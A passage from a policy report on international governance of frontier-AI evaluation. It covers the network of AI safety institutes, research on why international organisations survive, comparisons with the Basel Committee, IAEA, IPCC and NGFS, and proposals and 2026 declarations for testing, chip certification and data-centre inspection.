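The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. Each year they must summarise the existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report that is useful to governments without telling them what to do. The report does not cover military AI. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026.

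The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting where governments, companies, researchers and others discuss how to govern AI. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions, and the American government rejects UN governance of AI.

Neither body tests models. A company that hesitates to show an unreleased model to ten governments would be even less willing to show it to an organisation of 193 member states. The panel's members have other jobs and no laboratory, so to learn whether a new model can attack a power grid, they have to read what an institute or a company has published. A universal body therefore does seem to give up technical depth in exchange for consent.

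Leaving countries out is easier to justify for some kinds of work than for others. The Network's small size has not given its joint work great depth. Its joint exercises used public benchmarks, while the most revealing tests came from single institutes or pairs of them. Secrecy is a good reason to keep weapons-related tests among a few allies, but it does not justify leaving India or Brazil out of work that uses public tests and ends in public documents. The remaining argument for a small group is that a larger one works more slowly. That is a fair reason not to admit 193 governments at once, but a much weaker reason to exclude a few that bring languages or skills the members lack.

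The current exclusions therefore weaken the Network without making it illegitimate. China's absence mainly limits what the members can learn about widely used models, while leaving out large democracies mainly weakens their claim to represent others. As long as the members only recommend sound ways of measuring, countries outside the Network can ignore the advice. That would change if the members began to decide together which capabilities are too dangerous to release, because those decisions would affect people everywhere. The UN's Global Dialogue would be a fairer place to debate such limits, but it cannot enforce them and would depend on the institutes to find out whether a model exceeds them.

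## What makes an international body last and gain authority?

Admitting India or Brazil would do little good if the Network faded away. International bodies fade more often than one might expect, and some that survive for decades have hardly any influence. Political scientists have collected data on which kinds of organisation die, which keep meeting without achieving much, and what happens when members leave, but these data cover bodies with a permanent secretariat, which the Network lacks. Individual cases help fill this gap, especially those of two bodies about as informal as the Network.

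### How international organisations die

The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. She included only bodies with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist. The number depends on definitions. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar dataset that gives 200 out of 534.

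The dead organisations had lasted 23 years on average, and half of them died within two decades. Members formally dissolved 27 per cent of them, replaced 28 per cent with a successor and merged 19 per cent into another body. Another 22 per cent became inactive, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted these as dead after ten years without activity.

To find out which organisations were most at risk, she used a proportional hazards model, a method from medical statistics. The hazard is the risk that an organisation that has survived so far will die at a given age. The model assumes that a characteristic *x* multiplies this risk by the same factor at every age:

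*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*βx*)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the basic risk at age *t*, and *β* is the effect the researcher estimates from the data. Regional organisations in Europe were about seven times as likely to die as global ones. Technical and scientific bodies had some of the lowest risks, and organisations with many members were less likely to die than those with few. But this may be partly because successful organisations attract members.

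Of 47 international organisations that existed when the First World War began, about a third ceased to exist during the war or in the decade after it. Those that survived had, on average, twice as many members as those that did not. They included the International Telecommunication Union, the Universal Postal Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, all of which still exist.

The weights and measures bureau is an encouraging precedent for the Network, which is also devoted to measurement, but the Network has more in common with one of the bodies that did not last. The International Secretariat for the Unification of Pharmacological Terms began in 1902 with the modest aim of standardising the names of drugs. Any country could join in principle, but when the war broke out its only members were the United States and eight Western European states. Travel became difficult, money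 ran short and the work stopped. The World Health Organization eventually took over the task.

### Bodies that meet but achieve little

An organisation can also survive without doing its job. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations that promote trade among their members. She counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded at least as much with each other as their wealth, distance and other ties would predict. If it met but trade fell short, she called it a zombie. On this measure, about 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

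Gray attributes an organisation's vitality to the quality and freedom of its staff. Organisations were more often alive if their officials could make decisions without asking governments each time, and if their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship allowance the US State Department pays for a posting there. The Caribbean organisation CARICOM, for example, has its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana. Consultants reported that it struggled to fill senior posts and that young professionals stayed only long enough to improve their CVs.

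Both measures are rough. Trade depends on many things that a secretariat cannot control, so some of the zombies may be competent offices in regions where governments disagree. A hardship allowance reflects conditions in a city and is only indirect evidence about the people who work there. But Gray's basic point is convincing, because a list of existing organisations is very little help in judging which ones matter.

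### Why a large secretariat helps

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested whether an organisation's design affects its survival. They sampled 150 organisations and counted those whose work passed to a successor or another body separately from those that died. By 2014, 89 were still alive, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and 9 had joined another organisation.

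Having a secretariat with more than 50 staff was an organisation's clearest protection against death. In one of the complete models, the coefficient for a large secretariat is −2.22, which means that an organisation with one had about a ninth of the risk (e^(−2.22) ≈ 0.11) of an otherwise similar organisation with a small secretariat. The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 59 per cent of that risk.

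Only four large organisations in the sample ceased to exist. Enormous shocks ended three of them: the League of Nations, the Rhineland Commission and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. The fourth, a computing policy body called the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, closed because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO had become a competitor. People designing an AI body should probably worry more about this example than about the other three.

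Officials can keep an organisation going by finding compromises, taking on new tasks or looking for other donors. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency persuaded other governments to pay more. But governments may also hire more staff for organisations they already value, in which case a large staff is partly a result of support rather than its cause. Debre and Dijkstra leave this question open. Their data may also understate the staff of dead organisations, because they classified an organisation as small if they found no record of a sizeable staff, and records of dead organisations are often poor.

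Most forms of treaty flexibility, such as exit clauses, vague mandates and easy amendment procedures, made no clear difference to how long organisations survived, although they are meant to help organisations adapt. Debre and Dijkstra conclude that this raises questions about how durable informal networks are, but they could not test this because their sample contains no networks without a secretariat.

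### What happens when members leave

Governments have left international organisations 488 times since 1914, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). In earlier research, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that a country was more likely to leave if its foreign policy had diverged from the other members' or if other countries had already left. They found no link between nationalism and leaving between 1945 and 2014, although other researchers later did.

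In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined 532 organisations and found that one country's departure did not measurably raise the risk that an organisation would die. When a third of the members left, the risk roughly tripled, though the coefficient they report implies a somewhat larger increase. For example, 23 per cent of the members of OCAM, an economic organisation of French-speaking African states, left in 1974. More followed, and OCAM died in 1985.

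Surprisingly, organisations were less likely to die after the most powerful country in a region left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the shock can lead to reforms, and that the powerful country often returns when it finds no better alternative. The result calls for caution because it rests on 39 cases, counted by organisation and year, and only two of the affected organisations later died. Powerful countries may also belong mainly to organisations that were robust anyway. The evidence shows that organisations often survive a powerful member's exit, but it hardly shows that the exit is good for them.

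In about 40 per cent of withdrawals, the departing country later rejoined. *Exit from International Organizations*, a 2025 book by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, links leaving to lower investor confidence and a smaller chance of winning a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. But the average material loss was limited, so the consequences may not deter a government that cares little about its reputation.

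### What this means for a network without a treaty

The Network has no secretariat, so it would not appear in any of these datasets, and the statistics cannot give its chance of survival. Some of the reasons behind them still apply, however. Technical bodies probably last because every member gains from using the same measure, with or without a treaty. The Network is also only two years old, and organisations are vulnerable at that age.

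The finding about staff applies less directly to the Network. Staff defend an organisation when their careers depend on it, but the institutes' employees would keep their jobs if the Network ended. Governments would also lose little investment, since they did not have to negotiate a treaty or build a headquarters.

The Network has only ten members, so each withdrawal would remove 10 per cent of its membership. If the United States left and two other countries followed, the Network would have lost 30 per cent of its members, close to the share at which the risk tripled in older organisations. But a member can stop taking part in tests without leaving, as the United States did after the pilot exercise, so attendance is a better warning sign than the membership list.

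In her newer work, Gray proposes judging an organisation by comparing its meetings and activities with its own past. She distinguishes life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. The Network has kept meeting every five to eight months, but its work has changed more. It published the results of three joint testing exercises in its first nine months. In the following year and a half it published no new ones, but produced a list of principles and a guidance document. "Change" seems the fairest description so far, though "stagnation" would fit better if the planned work on agents produces only more documents.

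### Slaughter's case for networks of officials

The American legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter made the best-known argument that an international body can work without a treaty. In her book *A New World Order* (2004), she described how regulators, judges and legislators deal directly with their counterparts abroad instead of going through foreign ministries. Some of their networks exchange information, some help members enforce their own laws, and others bring national rules closer together.

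These networks exert influence through information, persuasion and professional reputation, and cannot issue orders. A bank supervisor who learns a better method from a colleague abroad can use it at home the following week, because she already has legal authority over banks. Slaughter saw this as an answer to a dilemma: governments need to cooperate on problems that cross borders, but people do not want a distant world government. In a network, power stays with national officials, whom voters can hold to account at least indirectly.

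One criticism of these networks is that they weaken accountability, because officials can agree on a rule in private and then present it to their parliaments as settled. Officials from powerful countries also tend to have more staff and expertise, so the method they all adopt is often theirs. Slaughter accepted that the networks needed to be more open, and proposed that legislators form their own networks to oversee them.

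In 2009, the legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier argued that international networks of officials work when everyone gains from using the same rule, but fail when a rule favours some countries over others or when members have a reason to cheat. His reason was that officials answer to governments, legislatures and industries at home, however well they get on with their foreign colleagues.

The Network's experience fits both accounts. Slaughter's theory explains why three institutes could exchange their code and settle a disagreement over maths scores without ministerial approval. Verdier's explains what happened when the US government instructed its institute to resist burdensome foreign regulation and promote American dominance of standards. Its scientists may have valued the joint tests as much as before, but they do not set the institute's priorities. Verdier's objection would become more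 serious if the Network tried to agree on which models are too dangerous to release, because that decision would cost some countries' companies far more than others'.

### Four bodies under pressure

Four bodies illustrate the effects of such pressures. Two are informal networks of financial authorities, one assesses climate science, and one has a treaty and its own inspectors.

| | Basel Committee | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) |
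|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreement among central bank governors, 1974; no treaty | Treaty in force since 1957; inspection duties under further treaties | Decision of two UN bodies, 1988; no treaty of its own | Voluntary agreement among central banks and supervisors, 2017 |
| Staff and money | Small secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements, mostly officials on loan | About 2,500 staff; budget of several hundred million euros | Small secretariat; voluntary contributions; unpaid authors | Secretariat at the Banque de France |
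| Use to national agencies | Common rules for supervising banks | Inspections, safety standards, training | An agreed account of the science | Climate scenarios for testing banks |
| Cost of leaving | High: foreign supervisors may distrust a country's banks | High: suspicion and loss of nuclear trade | Low: the reports remain public | Low: the scenarios remain public |
| When a powerful member objected | The US delayed new rules, and others then delayed theirs | The US suspended its participation in 1982 and soon returned | The US stopped paying in 2017 and announced its withdrawal in 2026; the work continued | The Federal Reserve left in 2025; the work continued |

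#### The Basel Committee

Central bank governors from the largest Western economies and Japan created the Basel Committee after the German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974 and left banks abroad with unpaid claims. The committee's decisions have no legal force, but more than 100 countries eventually adopted a rule it agreed on in 1988, and most of them had no seat on the committee. The rule required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed $8 million in capital for $100 million in ordinary company loans, but only $4 million for the same amount in home mortgages, because mortgages were given half the weight.

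The rule became law because the committee's members already supervised banks at home, so they could write it into national regulations and send inspectors to check compliance. Market pressure helped too. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard, and Japan and other countries had reason to fear that their banks would face obstacles in New York and London unless they joined. A country with weaker rules also risked making its banks look unsafe.

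The same connection between countries can also let a powerful member slow a new standard, without necessarily destroying the body that wrote it. The committee finished its main response to the 2008 financial crisis in December 2017. American regulators proposed rules to apply it in 2023, but large banks campaigned against them, and the regulators had not adopted them when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Britain then postponed its version until 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans, and the European Union delayed part of its own. The United States, Britain and the European Union all stayed on the committee, and the older rules remained in force.

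Basel also shows that authority does not guarantee good results. Before the 2008 crisis, the committee had agreed to let large banks use their own models to calculate some of their risks, and the rules as a whole did not prevent the crisis. Evaluation institutes that rely on developers' own test results run a similar risk.

#### The IAEA

The IAEA has far stronger legal foundations. Nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have promised by treaty to let it check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make bombs. A country that refuses draws suspicion and may lose access to foreign fuel and technology. These consequences discourage countries from leaving but cannot prevent it. North Korea left the agency in 1994, withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

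The United States suspended its participation in the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1982, after the agency's General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation, but returned the next year. The agency faced a harder test over Iraq. In March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks and found no such programme. The United States later failed to prevent ElBaradei's re-election.

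Independent inspectors could therefore contradict the agency's most powerful member and keep their jobs, but that member did not listen, even though the inspectors were right. The agency's authority is also uneven, because the five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily and only at sites they have offered.

#### The IPCC

The IPCC reviews existing studies rather than doing its own research. Hundreds of scientists do this work without pay, and governments approve each summary line by line. This slow procedure gives the summaries unusual authority, because a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the view of a few activists. The procedure also gives every government a chance to soften the wording.

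Critics have attacked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change over its politics and its mistakes. Its 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which gave opponents a good argument. The panel admitted the error in 2010, then joined the UN secretary-general in asking the world's science academies for an outside review. It later introduced rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for correcting errors. This response gave others a reason to keep trusting the panel.

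The United States ended its contributions to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2017, and other countries increased theirs. In 2025 American officials did not attend a planning meeting, and in January 2026 the government announced it was leaving. American scientists could still contribute as individuals. A body that summarises published research can manage without a powerful government as long as the research continues and scientists are free to take part.

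#### The Network for Greening the Financial System

The NGFS, which helps central banks and supervisors deal with climate risks to the financial system, resembles the AI Network most closely. It began in 2017 with eight members, has no treaty and issues only recommendations. Its best-known product is a set of climate scenarios that describe how temperatures, energy prices and national economies might develop. A central bank can use them to estimate how many of a bank's loans would fail if, say, a carbon tax rose quickly.

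The US Federal Reserve joined the network in December 2020. It used the scenarios in a 2023 exercise with six of the largest American banks, then left on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's inauguration. It said the network's work had broadened beyond the Federal Reserve's legal mandate. Another American bank regulator left in February.

The NGFS still had about 140 members after the Federal Reserve left. European supervisors could keep using its scenarios because they had their own banks to examine and their own legal powers. The Federal Reserve gave up little, since anyone can use the scenarios for free. Its departure shows that a technical network is vulnerable if a new government dislikes the purpose of the work, even when the methods have been useful.

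The NGFS scenarios also estimated economic damage from climate change using a study that *Nature* retracted in December 2025. Such errors are especially dangerous for a body without legal power, because its authority depends mostly on its reputation for accuracy.

### The American withdrawals of January 2026

The US government reviewed its memberships before it left many international bodies. An executive order of February 2025 required a review of every intergovernmental organisation to which the United States belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*, a blog post about their book). A presidential memorandum followed on 7 January 2026. Its title refers to bodies "contrary to the interests of the United States" (quoted in a United Nations University policy brief, 2026).

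The memorandum listed 66 bodies, nearly half of them part of the United Nations. They included the IPCC and the UN's main climate treaty, but also the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and a forum of European road research laboratories. American withdrawal from the World Health Organization, which Trump had ordered a year earlier, took effect later that month. The AI Network, the IAEA and the Basel Committee were not on the list.

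Technical work and a small budget did not protect the road laboratories from American withdrawal, and they may not protect the AI Network. The Network's absence from the list of withdrawals is weak evidence of American support. The administration may have valued the Network, or it may have seen no reason to formally leave a body that costs almost nothing and imposes no obligations. The older studies mostly examined countries leaving one organisation at a time, so they do not cover a case like this one, in which the United States left many in one month.

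### How the Network scores

The cases and statistics point to seven conditions that help a body last or gain authority. The scores below are a judgement about the Network in late 2026.

| Condition | The Network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A technical task from which all members gain | Compares test methods and avoids deciding how much risk is acceptable | Strong |
| Regular use to members' own agencies | Improves their tests, but most members have no legal duty that depends on the results | Medium |
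| Staff and money | No budget or secretariat; Britain coordinates | Weak |
| A cost to leaving | Almost none, since the guidance is public | Weak |
| A way into national law | Only the EU's AI Office enforces rules for frontier models | Weak |
| Ability to work without a powerful member | Completed two exercises without the US, using models it could obtain | Medium |
| A record of independence | Has admitted errors in its methods; has not yet contradicted a powerful member | Untested |

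Some of these conditions matter more than others. The Basel Committee and the NGFS both became influential with few staff, so the Network does not need to build even a small version of the IAEA. But both have a financial institution that pays people to organise the work year after year. Britain's coordinating role could serve the same purpose if it became permanent. If the role passes to another member every year or two, each new coordinator will have to learn the job and find new funding.

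A more serious obstacle to the Network's authority is that most of its members can only repeat its recommendations at home, whereas Basel's members could turn recommendations into rules that banks had to follow. The EU's AI Office is the exception. If it used the Network's methods to decide whether a developer had tested its model properly, companies around the world would have a commercial reason to learn them. But because a technical choice could then lead to a fine, other members might start to dispute methods they had previously accepted.

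Usefulness may be enough to keep the Network alive even if it never gains much authority. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *How do international organizations survive legitimacy crises?* proposes "pragmatic legitimacy", which is based on member states' self-interested calculations. This is a much lower standard than Buchanan and Keohane's, since a body can be useful to its members while ignoring everyone else. A member that saves six months of work by using another institute's code has a reason to stay, whatever it thinks of the Network's mandate. But this support lasts only as long as the Network produces things that members would otherwise have to make themselves.

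### Where the comparison breaks down

Older bodies had time to learn. The Basel Committee existed for about 14 years before it agreed on its capital rule, and the IPCC's two most recent full assessments came about eight years apart. The Network took 20 months from its launch to its first full guidance document, which is fast for an international body. In that time, however, the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete would grow about sixfold at the slower of UK AISI's two estimated rates and about nineteenfold at the faster one. A shared test suite can therefore become too easy before the members have agreed on how to score it, though advice such as "read the transcripts" should stay useful.

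Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that nuclear safety and public health bodies built trust over decades, often after accidents or epidemics that showed them what to change. The potential harm from AI may be too great, and the time to respond too short, for this kind of learning. AI incidents are also harder to define. The IAEA can give countries a common scale for nuclear incidents, but an AI incident may begin as a cyberattack and end as a biosafety failure in a laboratory. Members of an AI body would have to agree on what had happened before they could rate how serious it was.

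Bank supervisors can demand records, send in examiners and restrict a bank's business, while most AI institutes depend on the developer's permission. This difference matters, rather than the private ownership of AI systems that is often cited, because the banks that follow the Basel rules are mostly private too. When bank supervisors reach an agreement, they commit to using their powers in a certain way, but most of what AI institutes can promise each other depends on companies' consent. The comparison with the IAEA fails for a related reason. Governments can count and seal nuclear material, but anyone who obtains a copy of a model's weights can run it elsewhere while the original stays in place.

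The greatest difference is probably that AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China. When the Federal Reserve left the NGFS, each remaining central bank still had banks to examine. If the American government stopped cooperating completely, most of the AI Network's other members would have few frontier developers at home. The main exception, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. These members could still use access to their large markets to bargain, as Britain and the United States did when they pressed Japan in 1987, but they would probably lose early access to the most advanced American models.

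## Which proposals would give international evaluation more power?

Most of the Network's members cannot make a developer hand over a model or make anyone act on a test result. Researchers have proposed agreements and treaties that would change this, and in the autumn of 2026 governments and companies made several promises on the subject. Four questions help to compare these ideas: who would grant the power, what a developer would have to hand over, what would happen if it refused, and which political objection the idea would answer or make worse.

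| Proposal | Who grants the power | What a developer hands over | What follows a refusal | Objection answered | Objection made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Governments, by agreement | A model, once instead of several times | Whatever each country's law provides | Repeated tests burden companies | Voters depend on foreign officials |
| Certification of countries | Governments, through trade rules | Information and models, to its own regulator | Loss of chips or export markets | Foreigners would inspect companies | Rich countries form exclusive groups |
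| Inspection agency | States, by treaty | Data centre records and access | Loss of advanced chips | Officials bypass legislatures | A global body would control AI |
| Paris Call of November 2026 | Nobody; signatories make promises | Information on risks; some access for evaluators | Nothing stated | Foreign bodies give orders to companies | Evaluators have no power |
| Private auditing | The company, by contract | Whatever the contract provides | Bad publicity | Government regulates too much | Evaluators depend on developers |

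### Accepting another country's tests

Mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's test results, would change the least. Medicines regulators in the United States and the European Union already do something similar by relying on each other's inspections of drug factories. The US Food and Drug Administration first had to assess the inspectors of each EU country.

A developer might lend an unreleased model to UK AISI, and Canada, Japan and Singapore would accept its report. The developer would hand over the model once instead of four times, which would address the companies' 2024 complaint that each institute might have its own procedures. Fewer people would also handle a model without its safeguards.

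However, the arrangement would not let either country compel a developer to undergo testing. If the developer turned down the British request, Canada would have nothing to recognise. Recognition gives an institute leverage only if governments require a test before they allow a product on the market. A recognised report would then open several markets at once, and a developer that refused the test would lose access to all of them. The drug inspections matter to manufacturers because both sides can keep out medicines from a factory that fails.

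Recognition also removes the protection of repeated testing. Suppose each institute detects a dangerous capability 80 per cent of the time. If three institutes test the model independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. If two of them rely on the third's report, the chance rises to 20 per cent. The real difference would be smaller, because institutes that share methods tend to miss the same things, but it is still a good reason to keep a second test for the most serious dangers.

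Britain and Canada have taken a small step in this direction. In the October statement published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, they say they plan compatible standards "to enable recognition" of organisations' good AI security practices. The plan does not extend to the two countries accepting each other's test results.

Mutual recognition would suit governments that want to keep their own policies. After the Paris meeting of 9 November, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways (Libnanews, 2026). Under mutual recognition, Japan and Britain would only have to agree that a result is reliable, and each could still decide what to do about it. The political drawback is that Japanese voters would depend on British testers whom Japan's parliament cannot question.

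### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would set minimum standards and check whether a country's laws and regulators enforce them. Similarly, the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities and leaves them to inspect airlines. Countries in the scheme could ban imports of goods whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to sell that country the specialised chips needed to develop AI.

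Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies mainly on controlling access to chips. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and random audits would check that chips had not been diverted. Chips are a promising means of control because few companies make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment on the international list of nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

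A developer would deal only with its own government. Belfield would first require the developer to announce any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share its security arrangements and safety test results. Later, the developer might also have to submit a risk assessment and get approval before training begins. A company that refused could lose the right to assemble the large numbers of advanced chips it would need to train a frontier model.

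Under this scheme, no foreign official would enter a laboratory in California, which addresses part of the American objection. But the scheme would strengthen the Chinese complaint about exclusive groups, since a country could lose access to chips under standards it didn't help write.

The scheme would have most trouble with the United States. If the organisation refused to certify it because testing there is voluntary, the members would have to stop buying American AI products, and few governments would do that to their own businesses. A chip embargo would not work either, because American companies design most of the chips. The sanctions would therefore be most credible against countries that develop no frontier models. A defender could reply that American companies would press Washington to seek certification because they earn so much abroad. That might work for a mild standard, but probably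 not for one that the president had denounced as foreign control.

Measuring the computing power of a training run also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Governments rely on this measure because they often cannot know a model's abilities until it exists. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, an eighth of the threshold, and its developer would no longer have to announce it. Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few companies. That keeps the burden low, but it would exempt models with dangerous abilities that no longer took much computing power to develop. He acknowledges that big algorithmic improvements, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for his proposals.

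### Inspectors in the data centre

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has compared the institution he wants to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Belfield had already described how governments could build such an agency out of the existing institutes in five phases:

1. National institutes evaluate frontier models.
2. Their international network develops.
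3. Governments work out safeguards at the AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Governments have done the first and part of the second. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, so countries with no frontier developers to inspect would still have a reason to join.

Inspectors could check whether a data centre's chips are in use without seeing a company's secrets. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor does not learn what the chip is calculating.

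A fairly small sample would be enough to detect secret diversion of chips. If a company diverted 1 per cent of its chips, 300 random challenges would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one diverted chip.

But this works only for chips the auditor knows about, so Belfield also wants a registry. It does not show whether an announced training run will produce a dangerous model, and it cannot stop someone from copying a finished one. The agency would still need institutes that can test models.

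Its power would come from a treaty, which two-thirds of the US Senate would have to approve. It would therefore answer Senator Cruz's objection that Congress had not authorised such cooperation more fully than any other proposal. But it is also the clearest example of the global governance that the Trump administration rejects. Belfield expects that the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build.

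The Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch regards such plans as a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer hacking, and that the threat of prison or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' recklessness.

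Spielkamp is right about the speed, and governments can enforce old laws while they negotiate new ones. But hacking laws apply after a break-in and don't give anyone the right to examine a model beforehand. A prosecutor may also find it hard to prove that an executive intended what an AI agent did.

Belfield also considers a more radical plan, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models jointly with companies. He estimates that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4 and need five gigawatts of electricity, which few companies could afford. Under this plan, institutes would no longer have to ask a private developer for access. But the governments that paid for the model would also employ its testers, so the plan would need an independent evaluator even more than the present system.

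### The declarations of autumn 2026

Governments began to take up parts of these proposals in September 2026. On the 18th, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of "like-minded ministers" to strengthen cooperation on AI safety. The British–Canadian statement mentions the meeting but does not list the participants or any decisions.

Three days later, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a statement at the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch.

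The Call asks companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

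The demand for mandatory testing is weaker than it sounds because the Call addresses it to companies, which can promise to test every model and later drop the promise. Only a legislature can make testing compulsory. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding and creates neither a UN agency nor a global testing regime. The Call also leaves the thresholds undefined.

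Still, the institution would have real influence if states created it, because someone would have to decide which capabilities are serious enough to call governments together. The Network has avoided that kind of decision. According to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports exploring the idea and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel. The panel would need their help to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold.

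The next text came from Paris on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. He had discussed the subject with other leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), which summarises the French communiqué, reports executives from seven companies attended.

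More companies than that signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the text was still open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The three governments may have signed later, but neither list explains why Sakana AI is missing from the second.

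Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are on both lists. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. All of the Network's ten members except South Korea and the United States signed the Call for Control, the Paris Call or both.

The Paris text is more detailed than the Call for Control. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and they recognise a role for the Network in making results comparable. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Governments outside the Network, such as Brazil's, could then compare several models on the same measure without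 asking a member for help.

The promises on access are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already decides which outsiders see its models can therefore keep doing so. A firmer clause commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. A second firm clause requires strict compliance with standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This may matter in the EU, which has such standards and an AI Office that can enforce them, but it adds little in countries without binding standards for frontier models.

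Governments also recognise the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, and they commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers. On incidents, the signatories want to align their definitions and explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews notes that the French communiqué gives neither a timetable nor sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the declaration can be without the two leading AI countries. The reply is that a binding text would probably have driven away the companies that did sign. The public repository is the best test of whether the signatories meant what they promised,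 because anyone will be able to check whether it exists and what it contains.

The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the urgent priorities, next to transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian version differs by one word, leaving out verification. The difference may only reflect a late change to the draft, but verification is the priority that would require companies to let outsiders check their claims.

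Britain will have the next opportunity when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to make AI central to the presidency, and he wants to advance international standards with help from UK AISI. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Brazil, none of which is on the published lists for either declaration. But it cannot enforce its decisions, and it normally makes them by consensus, so the American government could block a text it disliked. In November 2025, though, the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while the United States boycotted the summit.

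Britain takes over the chair from the United States, which had scheduled its own summit in Miami for mid-December 2026. Prompt reporting of incidents seems the most likely of Burnham's proposals to win wide support, because Washington and Beijing have already agreed in principle to warn each other and OpenAI supports a duty to disclose.

### Would private auditors relieve the institutes or replace them?

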